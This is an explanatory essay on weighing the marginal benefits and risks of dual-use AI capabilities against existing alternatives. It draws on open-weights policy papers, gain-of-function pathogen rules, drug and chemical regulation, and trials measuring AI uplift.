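# Judging the claimed benefits of dual-use AI capabilities against existing alternatives

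## What it means to judge a benefit against existing alternatives

Judging the benefit of a dual-use AI capability against existing alternatives means asking how much good its release adds to what those alternatives would have delivered. A dual-use capability serves both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair the software and the people who break into it, and a model that answers questions about viruses may help a vaccine laboratory or someone who wants to start an outbreak. Developers who release such models usually defend the decision by pointing to the good the capability will do. That good is often real, but some of it would have happened anyway because other software, other AI models or human experts already do part of the same work.

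A capability's comparator is the existing alternative against which someone measures its benefit or risk. Gross benefit is all the good people do with the capability, including what they would have done without it. Marginal benefit is the good people do with the capability minus the good they would have done with the comparator. Marginal risk is the expected harm with the capability available minus the expected harm without it, where expected harm is the sum of possible harms, each weighted by its probability.

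Suppose a company advertises a model that finds 90 critical bugs a quarter in the software that hospitals run. The hospitals' existing scanning tools would find 80 of those bugs and no others. The model's gross benefit is 90 bugs found a quarter, and its marginal benefit is 10. The advertisement is true, but the hospitals would lose only a ninth of the advertised benefit if the company kept the model to itself.

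Now add the criminals. Suppose they would exploit 9 bugs a quarter with the model and 4 with the tools they already have.

| Per quarter | With the model | With existing tools only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical bugs that defenders find | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Bugs that criminals exploit | 9 | 4 | 5 |

Comparing gross benefit with gross harm gives 90 to 9, or ten to one. If the company subtracts what existing tools would do anyway from both sides, the comparison becomes 10 to 5, or two to one. Mixing the two methods causes the worst distortion. A company that subtracts existing tools' contribution from its risks but reports its benefits in full gets 90 to 5, or eighteen to one. A critic who does the reverse gets 10 to 9, which makes the same release look barely worth having. Finding a bug is not equivalent to exploiting one, so none of these ratios settles whether to release, but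 they show how much the apparent case for or against a release can depend on the accounting method.

A marginal count of 10 doesn't prove that the marginal benefit is small, either. Those ten bugs may be the deeply buried ones that matter most. Or the model may find the other 80 in a day instead of a month, a time saving the comparator could not have provided. The figure of 80 also needs justifying, since a scanner finds bugs only if someone runs it, and it goes out of date as the alternatives improve. Semafor reported in August 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had found the most capable open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. With a gap that short, a release that adds a lot of benefit in January may add much less by the autumn, and the risk it adds may shrink too.

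### Who decides, and between what

Three groups have to make such judgements. The most directly involved are the people inside an AI company who approve or block a release. They have fairly wide discretion. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before the model is released. Regulators are the second group, and some regulatory frameworks require companies to report why they went ahead with a deployment (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). Funders make a similar choice when they decide whether to pay for a new model or for better use of existing tools.

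A developer can release a model in several ways, or not at all. The most restrictive option is to keep the model to itself. Under restricted access, the developer releases the model only to approved users, or only through a service it monitors, such as a chatbot on a website or an API, an interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. Defender-first release gives selected defenders early access and everyone else access later. The least restrictive option is open weights, where the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Anyone can download them, and the developer cannot recall them.

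*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic treatment of release decisions, illustrates the case for giving defenders a new model first. Public release gives the newest model to defender and attacker alike, whereas early release to the defender leaves the attacker one generation behind. In one set of runs, both sides gained equally from each new model. As the shared model advanced from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's Mythos, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare barely improved, from −13.79 to −13.22. These numbers depend on estimates elicited from a panel of language models, so they are not real-world measurements, but they show how a large gain in the defender's capabilities may leave the defender scarcely better off if the attacker gains too.

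These options can also be compared with one another. Suppose vetted security teams with restricted access would find 8 of the 10 extra bugs in the hospital example. Releasing open weights would then lead to 10 more bugs being found than having no model, but only 2 more than restricted access. A developer who wants to justify open weights has to do so on the basis of those 2 bugs.

### Where the idea comes from

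In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) urged AI developers to make that last comparison. They considered three common arguments for open release: that it lets outsiders examine a model, speeds up progress, and spreads control beyond a few companies. For each, they asked how far the benefit extends to highly capable models and whether a less risky arrangement could provide it. Funders of dangerous pathogen research have asked applicants to make a similar comparison.

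Their answers were useful partly because they differed by type of benefit. They thought open release most helps people who build new applications on top of a model. It does less to advance the most powerful systems, because the computing power, data and staff for that work are concentrated in a handful of large laboratories. For safety research, the benefit depends on what the researcher needs. Sending a model questions through an API is often enough to test its behaviour, but studying its internal workings requires nearly complete access.

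Seger and colleagues proposed substitutes for open weights, including staged release of successively larger versions, downloads for vetted researchers, outside audits, and bounties for people who report safety failures. They also list the drawbacks of each. Staged release delays the benefits and may lose customers to a competitor. A developer that picks its own auditor may pick a friendly one. An early bounty trial at OpenAI drew more than 1,500 submissions for $20,000 in prizes, but the company saw few discoveries beyond what its own testers had already noticed. A fair comparison therefore has to consider whether an alternative is actually in use. If no company has built the research interface that would replace open weights, that interface isn't yet providing any of the benefit.

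Seger and colleagues also used the concept of counterfactual possession, from AI governance researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. It refers to how likely an attacker or a defender would be to get the relevant knowledge without publication. The more likely this is, the less publication changes what either of them can do. A developer who argues that attackers could get the knowledge elsewhere therefore has to ask whether defenders could too.

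The debate that followed focused on attackers. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, credits a policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others with urging practitioners to consider the marginal risk of open models relative to closed models or older technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, then turned this advice into a six-step procedure. The analyst first identifies the threat, the likely attackers and their resources. The second step describes the risk that exists without open models, and the third describes existing defences. In the fourth, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. The fifth assesses how easily society could defend against the added risk, and the sixth states the assumptions and uncertainties.

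Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this procedure and found six of them incomplete. They added that this did not make the studies wrong, but that none of the six was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk. They rated the marginal risk from automated bug-finding as low, because attackers already had tools for it and defenders could use the new models too. They were judging the models of early 2024, and assumed that better models would not drastically change the balance between attack and defence. The procedure doesn't always favour release. They found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models let people with no skill in photo editing produce pictures of a chosen victim, even on a phone.

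Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk but no equivalent procedure for benefits. They implicitly compare open models with closed ones when they list benefits such as more innovation and better access for scientists, and they note several limits on these benefits. They acknowledge that their procedure is an incomplete guide to release decisions, since it provides no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risk and ignores what society forgoes when a developer does not release a model openly.

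By January 2025, the idea of judging risks against existing alternatives had become close to orthodox. Bengio (2025), in the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, recorded a "high-level consensus" that people should evaluate the risks of greater openness in terms of marginal risk. This was a consensus about method and concerned only open release, and according to the report, most research on open models did not use that method at the time. Bengio listed "trading off marginal risks with marginal benefits" among the challenges still facing policymakers.

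In the second edition, from February 2026, Bengio and colleagues endorse marginal risk less strongly. They present it as "one approach" to open models, call it "complex in practice", and warn that small increases in risk can add up. The first edition also gave this warning, so the change is mostly one of emphasis. Still, a reader who knows only the 2025 wording will think the matter more settled than it is.

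### The other half of the comparison

Companies now use the method well beyond open models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that developers of the most advanced models increasingly assess marginal risk, and describes the practice as sensible in general. Ziosi and colleagues see the same trend and note that companies choose different comparators, but they find only "limited reference" to costs and benefits in some of the companies' safety frameworks.

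A single paper can treat benefits and risks differently. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper and colleagues write that open weights have "clear benefits", including innovation, safety research and wider access. They also write that it is unclear how much counterfactual risk open models pose compared with closed ones. Both statements may well be right, but they apply the word "counterfactual" only to the risk.

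*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) is one exception. It contains a scoring guide for assessors of an organisation's AI project. The assessor checks whether the team has considered the existing approach to the problem and approaches that use no AI, then grades how strong the reason is to believe that the AI system would do better. The guide therefore tests marginal benefit, although it doesn't use that term. It applies to a system with a defined job inside a business process, where the existing approach is usually easy to identify. This is harder for a general-purpose model, which has thousands of uses, each with its own comparator.

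That difficulty is one defence of the present practice. Nobody can predict everything people will do with a new model, so requiring proof of marginal benefit might block useful models only because their uses were hard to foresee. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or public goods are involved. A developer might also say that customers already make the comparison, since they will not pay for a model that does no more for them than the tools they have.

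These are fair points, but they don't justify using the gross figure. Uncertainty about uses is a reason to give a range for the marginal benefit. The customer's test covers only what the customer gains. A hospital that buys the bug-finding model has no reason to count the break-ins that the same release makes possible elsewhere, and if the weights are free to download, there is no purchase to use as evidence. A developer that justifies a risk to society by citing the benefit to society is making a claim about what society gains, and that gain is relative to some alternative, even if no one names it.

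Developers now routinely measure the risk of a new capability against what already exists. Do they, and the regulators and funders who deal with them, measure the benefit the same way? In the hospital example, a committee that subtracts 4 from 9 to report a marginal risk of 5 should also subtract the benefit of existing alternatives from the 90.

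## Choosing the alternative to compare with

The hospital example assumed that the alternative was existing scanners, which would find 80 of the 90 bugs. In a real assessment, someone has to choose the alternative, and that choice can change the estimated marginal benefit more than how carefully it is measured afterward. An assessor can make the choice in four steps.

1. Restate the advertised benefit as an end. "Finds flaws by writing working exploits" describes a method. The hospitals want fewer exploitable bugs in the software they run, and they have little reason to care how they get there.
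2. List what already serves that end. For the hospitals, the list would include ordinary scanners, older or narrower AI models, security contractors, and restricted access to the new model itself.
3. Choose the best realistic alternative. This is the option with the best balance of benefit and risk among those that people could actually use over the period in question.
4. Justify the choice. The assessor records why the other candidates lost, what evidence supports the winner's performance, and when someone should look again.

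A workable end is one that the intended beneficiaries would recognise as what they want and that an assessor can count. If a developer defines the end as "machine-written exploits for hospital software", the definition is too narrow, because only another exploit-writing model could count as an alternative. "Healthier patients" is too broad, since the list of alternatives would have to include nurses and ventilation and would be too long to complete. An assessor can usually find a workable end in the developer's own argument for release. For example, if a company defends its model on the grounds that defenders will fix more bugs, the end is fixing bugs.

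If the bug-finding model also helps train junior security staff, that use needs a separate list of alternatives, such as courses and teaching by colleagues instead of scanners.

### Weak and idealised comparators

Comparing a capability with a weak alternative overstates its benefit. The overstatement is greatest when the comparison is with no alternative, which measures only the gross benefit, and smaller when it is with an outdated model or a scanner left on its default settings. An idealised alternative makes the benefit look too small, because it assumes results that nobody gets in practice.

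Suppose the hospitals' scanners would find 80 bugs if every hospital ran them, but now find only 60 because a quarter of the hospitals never do. Suppose also that vetted security teams with restricted access to the new model would find eight in ten of the bugs that the scanners miss. Open release would lead to 90 bugs being found, as before.

| Comparator | Bugs found without open release | Marginal benefit of open release |
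|---|---|---|
| No tools at all | 0 | 90 |
| Scanners as hospitals use them now | 60 | 30 |
| Scanners in every hospital | 80 | 10 |
| Scanners as used now, plus restricted access for vetted teams | 84 | 6 |
| Scanners in every hospital, plus experts no hospital can afford | 90 | 0 |

The model's marginal benefit ranges from 0 to 90, depending on which row it is compared with. The top and bottom rows are easy to dismiss. The choice among the middle three depends on who is deciding, because an alternative is realistic only if somebody can bring it about. The developer cannot make hospitals run their scanners, but it can offer restricted access, so it should compare open release with the 84 for restricted access and claim a marginal benefit of 6. For a health ministry that is choosing between buying the model and paying technicians to run the scanners, the alternative is the 80 that the technicians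 would achieve, and the marginal benefit is 10.

Whichever comparator the assessor picks for the benefit also has to serve for the risk.

### The alternatives test in pathogen research

Biologists had this argument before AI developers did. In 2011 two research groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. This was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Supporters said it would help the world prepare for a pandemic, and critics feared that it might start one. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.

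*Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, set out the terms for ending the pause. It covered research expected to create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and it listed eight principles for such projects to satisfy. One required that the potential benefits to society justify the potential risks. Another required that there be "no feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods to address the same question" at less risk.

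It is hard to find out whether this test, which looks demanding, ever stopped a project. The guidance did not bind federal agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), only the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) built a review process around it, and HHS published neither its reviewers' assessments nor the number of projects that scientists withdrew after referral.

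The philosopher Nicholas Evans argued in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* (2018) that the test could exclude almost nothing, because an alternative must answer "the same question". In the life sciences, he points out, changing the method usually changes the question, at least slightly. There are exceptions. A scientist who wants to know whether a flu virus with a substituted surface protein will bind to human cells can use a weakened virus, or study the protein without any live virus. But the experiments that caused the dispute were about which mutations change the behaviour of a particular virus in the laboratory. Safer studies may answer related questions of equal value to public health, but not that exact question, so they do not count as alternatives under the guidance as worded.

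Evans considers four defences of the wording. One is that funders should back any sound project whose benefits exceed its risks, without guessing which question most deserves an answer. He replies that supporters of gain-of-function research defend it by its uses in vaccines, treatments and disease surveillance, and that funders already choose between questions on those grounds. Another defence appeals to scientific freedom, which has value apart from its results. Evans agrees that it has such value, but points out that society already limits this freedom where research endangers other people. He thinks asking scientists to pick a safer question that serves the same purpose is a small further limit.

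A subtler defence relies on the advice behind the guidance, in which the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory committee, told reviewers to look for safer approaches that would yield "the same or very similar information". Evans answers that nobody can judge similarity without knowing what the information is for. The ferret experiments identified exact mutations in particular strains, and an agency that wants to look for those mutations in nature will find few substitutes for the experiments. If it wants to know which changes wild flu viruses are likely to undergo, other methods may serve it better because they cover a wider range of viruses, though less precisely.

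Comparing methods by the ends they serve doesn't always favour the safer one. After the 2014 pause began, the government let some MERS studies continue because they aimed to produce a laboratory animal in which scientists could study the disease. Evans thinks the riskier approach may have been uniquely useful for that purpose.

The last defence is that properly weighing benefits against risks makes an alternatives test unnecessary. Evans responds with an invented case in which a risky experiment has a 90% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 10 million people, and a 0.01% chance of causing a pandemic that kills a billion. An alternative has the same probabilities, but its vaccine would save 9.9 million people and its pandemic would kill 10 million.

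| | Risky experiment | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 9,000,000 | 8,910,000 |
| Expected deaths | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected net lives saved | 8,900,000 | 8,909,000 |

Judged alone, the risky experiment passes easily, since it saves 90 expected lives for each expected death it causes. But the alternative would do better by 9,000 expected lives, because it gives up 90,000 expected lives of benefit and avoids 99,000 expected deaths. (The paper gives the difference as about 9,090, but this error doesn't change the ranking.) Under the 2017 guidance, the alternative could still fail, either because it may address a different question or because a vaccine that saves 9.9 million people is not "equally efficacious" when the other saves 10 million.

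The example shows that the comparison matters, but not that safer alternatives are usually better. Its result depends on the two experiments being equally likely to succeed. If the alternative's chance of producing a vaccine were 89.9% instead of 90%, its expected net benefit would drop to 8,899,100 lives, below that of the risky experiment. An assessor who prefers the safer option therefore needs good evidence that it works.

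Evans proposes rewording the test to cover a reasonable range of experiments that promote the same aims, or making the comparison part of the principle on risks and benefits. He also suggests that governments pay for comparative studies in advance, so that reviewers could consult something like case law instead of starting afresh with each proposal. AI developers could use a similar shared, dated record of how well scanners, older models and human experts perform. Each company would then not need to invent its own comparator, and would find it harder to pick one that exaggerates its model's benefits.

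### How often the risky method was unique

Some evidence on alternatives already existed, because the government had commissioned an analysis from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, during the funding pause. Evans reports that the analysis found gain-of-function research uniquely useful for only 9 of 24 scientific and public health goals for influenza, and for 3 of 13 for coronaviruses. Anyone who cited one of the other 25 goals to defend this risky research had to compare it with an alternative.

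*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, which Rocco Casagrande presented to the federal advisory board in January 2016, compared the benefits of gain-of-function research with those of "alternative research and innovations". The findings differed a good deal by the purpose of the research. It found that making flu viruses grow faster was the only way to expand vaccine production in the near term, and that testing whether a virus could escape a drug still in development was critical to getting the drug approved. The case for making animal flu viruses more infectious, transmissible or virulent was weaker. Such experiments helped officials judge which strains might cause a pandemic, particularly when a virus had just emerged, but other data contributed more.

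The 2017 guidance exempted high-yield strains grown for vaccines from its definition of enhanced pathogens. In the Gryphon analysis, these strains were one of the clearest unique benefits of gain-of-function research. Because they did not have to pass the alternatives test, nobody could fairly cite them to defend experiments that did have to pass it.

These counts don't measure the size of a benefit. One unique goal may matter more than ten shared ones, and a method that isn't unique may still be faster or more reliable than its rivals. *Additional Interview Data* (Meyer and Casagrande, 2016) reports on interviews with 86 people, including virologists, safety staff and officials. Many of the virologists wanted to use safer approaches where they could, but they often didn't know whether results from a weakened strain would hold for the natural one, and funders and journals showed little interest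 in the dull work of finding out. Some virologists also worried that studies relying only on alternatives would be less rigorous, and that their grants and careers would suffer. The virologists had an obvious stake in the outcome, but an alternative that nobody has validated is still a doubtful comparator. They suggested paying for the validation, which would be useful whether or not the alternatives prove adequate.

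Gryphon also needed a baseline for risk and chose natural, or wild-type, strains, partly because many of the safer research methods would use them anyway. It initially used the 1918 pandemic flu virus as a benchmark for how serious an increase in risk was. There was little talk at the time of halting research on the natural 1918 virus, so Casagrande's team treated it as a reasonable marker of the "maximum allowable risk".

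The benchmark soon changed from the 1918 virus to the 1957 pandemic virus. In Casagrande's February 2016 presentation of the analysis, the 1957 virus posed the greatest risk, because people who had caught the 2009 strain now had some protection against the related 1918 virus. Each person infected with the 1957 virus would infect about 1.7 others, compared with roughly 1.2 for the 1918 virus today, but it kills only 0.35% of those infected, compared with up to 5% for the 1918 virus. Measured against the 1957 virus, making a strain more transmissible adds little to the risk, while making it deadlier can multiply the risk by ten or more.

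Casagrande concluded that choosing a particular strain was arbitrary. Comparing with one could help a laboratory decide whether it needed stronger precautions, but it couldn't show whether the benefits were worth the risk. He wanted the government to settle that question by limiting how risky research could be at each level of laboratory containment. An AI company that compares its model with one a competitor has already released faces the same difficulty, since the competitor's model may itself be too dangerous.

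### From an alternatives test to a funding ban

*High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found that gain-of-function research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and cause disease. But the GAO found that there was still no broad agreement on how far the research had led directly to vaccines or treatments. It based these findings on 11 publications, several biosecurity reports and interviews with eight experts.

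Seven of the eight experts interviewed agreed that the research had advanced knowledge, though one of them called the advances incremental. The experts split four to four on whether it had helped lead to vaccines and treatments. One said it had let scientists quickly grow the COVID-19 virus in cell culture to test a vaccine. Another said developers make vaccines against threats found in nature, and nobody knows whether a mutation made in a laboratory will ever appear there.

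GAO chose its experts to cover a range of views, so the split doesn't measure opinion across the field. But it shows that agreement can weaken when an assessor moves from a method's immediate product, knowledge, to the protection from disease that justifies the spending. Nearly all the experts agreed that the research produced knowledge, but they divided evenly on whether it had helped protect against disease. The four who credited the research described a contribution to vaccines. To establish a marginal benefit, they would also need to show that the vaccines would have come later, or worked less well, without the research.

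Six months after GAO's report, the government dropped the 2017 approach. Its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), issued on 20 July, replaced the 2017 guidance and several earlier and later policies. It prohibits federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. To meet the definition, research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or changing which species it can infect. It must also be capable of serious harm to society.

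If work might produce such an outcome, the scientist and an institutional committee prepare a risk-benefit assessment and a plan to keep the project out of the prohibited class. An independent review body then advises the funding agency. A footnote says reviewers should weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against the possible harm. But the text has no counterpart to the 2017 alternatives test, so no one is required to ask whether a safer experiment would serve the same end, although the review body writes its own criteria and could add the question.

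The omission can cause errors in both directions. A borderline project might pass because its benefits exceed its risks, even though a safer experiment would have done as well, which is the mistake in Evans's vaccine example. A project in the prohibited class loses its funding even if it has no alternative. The Gryphon analysis found that changing the range of animals a coronavirus can infect was critical for creating animal models of human disease. Such work now falls under the ban if it could also cause serious harm to society. The policy states that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, but it doesn't explain how to reconcile that statement with the ban.

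A ban has an advantage over the old test because a scientist can't escape it by defining the research question narrowly. But it still depends on clear wording, which scientists complain this policy lacks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that even some supporters of tighter rules feared the vague language would cause confusion. One such supporter, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thought the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). The same article reported complaints that the policy describes the trade-off between risk and benefit too broadly for researchers to predict whether an experiment will break the rules.

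The policy largely exempts purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. It therefore does not prohibit building a biological AI model in itself. But the rules apply in full if a laboratory seeks federal money to make an agent that such a model has designed.

### Comparators for medicines and chemicals

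Regulators of medicines and chemicals have long compared products with existing alternatives, but they differ in how much weight they give the comparison. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) benefit-risk framework for new drugs, reviewers describe the disease and the current treatment options before assessing the drug's own benefits and risks. A serious side effect may be acceptable if patients have no other treatment but unacceptable if they have three good ones. The comparison informs the FDA's judgement, but a new drug doesn't generally have to outperform existing treatments to be approved.

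In Germany, the comparison with existing treatment affects a new drug's price but not whether it can be sold. The Federal Joint Committee, which decides what the public health insurance system covers, names an "appropriate comparator therapy" for the drug. It then decides whether the manufacturer has demonstrated an added benefit over that therapy, and this decision is used in the price negotiations. A drug with no demonstrated added benefit can usually stay on the market but can't command a higher price than the comparator. Manufacturers often dispute the committee's choice of comparator, but they can't improve their results simply by choosing a weak one.

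Chemicals regulators come closest to the test that Evans wanted. The Government of Canada's *Examining opportunities to support the transition to safer chemicals in Canada* distinguishes risk assessment, which establishes whether a substance is safe enough, from alternatives assessment, which establishes which option is safer and feasible in cost and performance. The options need not be chemicals, so someone who wants to keep insects off a crop might compare a pesticide with a net. The OECD's *Guidance on Key Considerations* sets out minimum requirements for deciding whether a replacement is safer, considering both its hazards and people's exposure to it.

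The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, requires this comparison. A company that wants to keep using a listed substance of very high concern must submit an analysis of alternatives with its application. If the company can't show that it adequately controls the risk, the European Commission may authorise the use only if the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative substance or technology exists. In judging suitability, the Commission considers whether switching would reduce the overall risk and whether the alternative is technically and economically feasible for the applicant.

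The word "technology" makes REACH broader than the 2017 pathogen guidance, since a company can't dismiss an alternative merely because it works differently. The feasibility condition ensures that an applicant isn't held to an alternative it could never use. But it also gives the applicant a reason to exaggerate the cost of switching, and the Commission depends heavily on the applicant for that information. An AI developer would be in the same position if it had to explain why restricted access could not deliver most of the benefit of open weights, because the developer knows best what a monitored service would cost to run.

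## Measuring the benefit a capability adds

After choosing a comparator, an assessor still has to measure the difference between it and the new tool. In the hospital example, this means finding out that the scanners would catch 80 bugs and the new model 90. The most convincing method is to assign people at random to the new tool or the best existing one and compare the results. The other methods, roughly from strongest to weakest, are head-to-head tests on equal terms, tests that take the tool away, before-and-after comparisons, and surveys or expert estimates. They are usually cheaper, but each leaves more room for something other than the tool to explain the difference.

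### Randomised trials against the best existing tool

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening is a good model for measuring benefit, though the capability it tested is not dual-use, since software that reads mammograms gives nobody a new way to cause serious harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans by risk, so that one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. The trial therefore compared AI-supported screening with the service women already received, at its usual quality.

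The counts come from a *Lancet* press release, which ecancer published as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 76 more |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 | 11 fewer |
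| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% | 6.7 points |

The gross benefit is 338 cancers found, and the marginal benefit is about 76. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so the extra detections didn't come with more false alarms.

The evidence is weaker for cancers found between screenings, which are often more aggressive. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but not statistically significantly so. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The press release nevertheless credited AI with a 12% reduction. On this measure, the researchers set out to show only that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and they did.

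The counts also show how a detection rate can overstate a tool's benefit. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found afterwards. Some of the other 65 or so would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have made the woman ill. Even if both groups had had the same number of later cancers, the share found at screening would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%.

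The same design works for a new AI model if the control group gets an older one. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried this in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model (trains it further). METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar study of risk, in which the makers of Beam, an open model, compared it with an existing open model.

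Even in a randomised trial, control participants may use AI tools after hours, swap tips with the other group, or come across AI through a search engine, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI. If people already get AI answers with every web search, those answers are part of the existing alternative, and the control group should have them. But a control participant who secretly uses the new model spoils the comparison, usually by making the marginal benefit look too small.

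Small trials easily miss real gains. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that after the first 80,033 women in the Swedish trial, radiologists with AI had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and those without had found 5.1, a difference that was not yet statistically significant. So a company that tests its model on 40 people and finds no significant difference has not shown that the marginal benefit is zero. Small trials can also produce flukes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a strict threshold for new causal claims, a p-value below 0.005. (The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the tool had no effect.) The Swedish result for the share of cancers found at screening had a p-value of 0.031, so it would not meet this threshold.

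The Center for Global Development points out that a trial can also take two years or longer, by which time the model may no longer be available. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running trials independently of companies' release schedules, ideally every six months, and identifies a shortage of skilled staff, not cost, as the main obstacle.

### Head-to-head tests on equal terms

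A head-to-head test gives the same task to both tools without recruiting people to use them. It can be quick, and other researchers can repeat it, but it's fair only if both tools get the same budget, information and expert help. If a company's engineers spend a week tuning the new model but run a rival scanner with its default settings, the result partly reflects the engineers' work.

*AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can improve the code used to train AI models, using a strict comparison with the existing code. When a task involves training, both versions run on the same hardware with the same twelve-hour limit and scoring, so any gain must come from the agent's changes.

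When systems are compared under a resource limit, the limit has to be enforced for all of them. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a comparison of three systems that build prediction models automatically, all with the same nominal time limit. Two treated it as a hard limit, but the paper's own system checked it only when deciding whether to start another round, so it could overrun. The results were still extremely significant, because a significance test cannot detect that one system had more time. When budgets are equal, a simpler method may do better. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found that two methods in which small language models review and revise their own answers did worse than repeatedly sampling new answers with the same budget.

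How much of an advertised gain could a simpler tool have delivered? Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, took 36 prediction tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*-family journals, each of which had introduced a new deep-learning model. They had an AI model quickly build an alternative for each task, and calculated how much of the gain it recovered:

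share recovered = (alternative's score − trivial score) ÷ (new model's score − trivial score)

The trivial score is what a fixed guess would get, such as always predicting the average. The median share was 95.5%, and the alternative matched or beat the published model on 12 of the 36 tasks. In the hospital example, the trivial score is zero bugs found, so the scanners' share is 80 ÷ 90, or 89%.

Some of the alternatives weren't very simple, since the AI was free to train neural networks. Its instructions also usually included the published score. All 36 studies had made their data public, so they may not represent other studies. Still, a developer could run this kind of check before announcing a benefit.

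### Taking the tool away

Another approach is to remove the capability and see how much worse the results get. When researchers remove one component of an AI model, they call this an ablation. An ablation can show that the component helps, but not that a simpler model would do worse, so Ellington and colleagues treat the two comparisons separately. When researchers take a tool away from people, they measure how much it helps compared with going without it. This equals the marginal benefit only if going without is people's best alternative.

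*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's best-known trial. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on the software projects in question for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or withheld AI on each. On tasks without AI, the programmers could still use search engines.

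| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 38% less |
| Programmers' prediction | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

After the trial, the programmers believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time, but the times they had logged for each task showed that it had slowed them down. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time. Becker and colleagues cautioned that the result did not mean AI was unhelpful in other settings or that later models would be unhelpful. The trial tested tools from the first half of 2025 and provides little evidence about today's tools, but it is still a strong reason not to rely on users' impressions.

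METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that when AI was allowed, tasks took 18% less time for the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial and 4% less for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks likely to benefit most.

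Taking AI away can also exaggerate its benefit. One of the first trial's researchers, quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, observed that people with a lot of AI experience may become worse at programming without it. Their performance would then drop sharply when they lost access, even if they once managed nearly as well alone. METR's later pilot with two AI models reduces both problems, because everyone works on the same task and nobody has to give up AI.

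### Before-and-after comparisons

The simplest comparison is between the same people or firms before and after they adopt a tool, but other things change at the same time. For example, firms that adopt a new tool early may already be growing faster than the rest.

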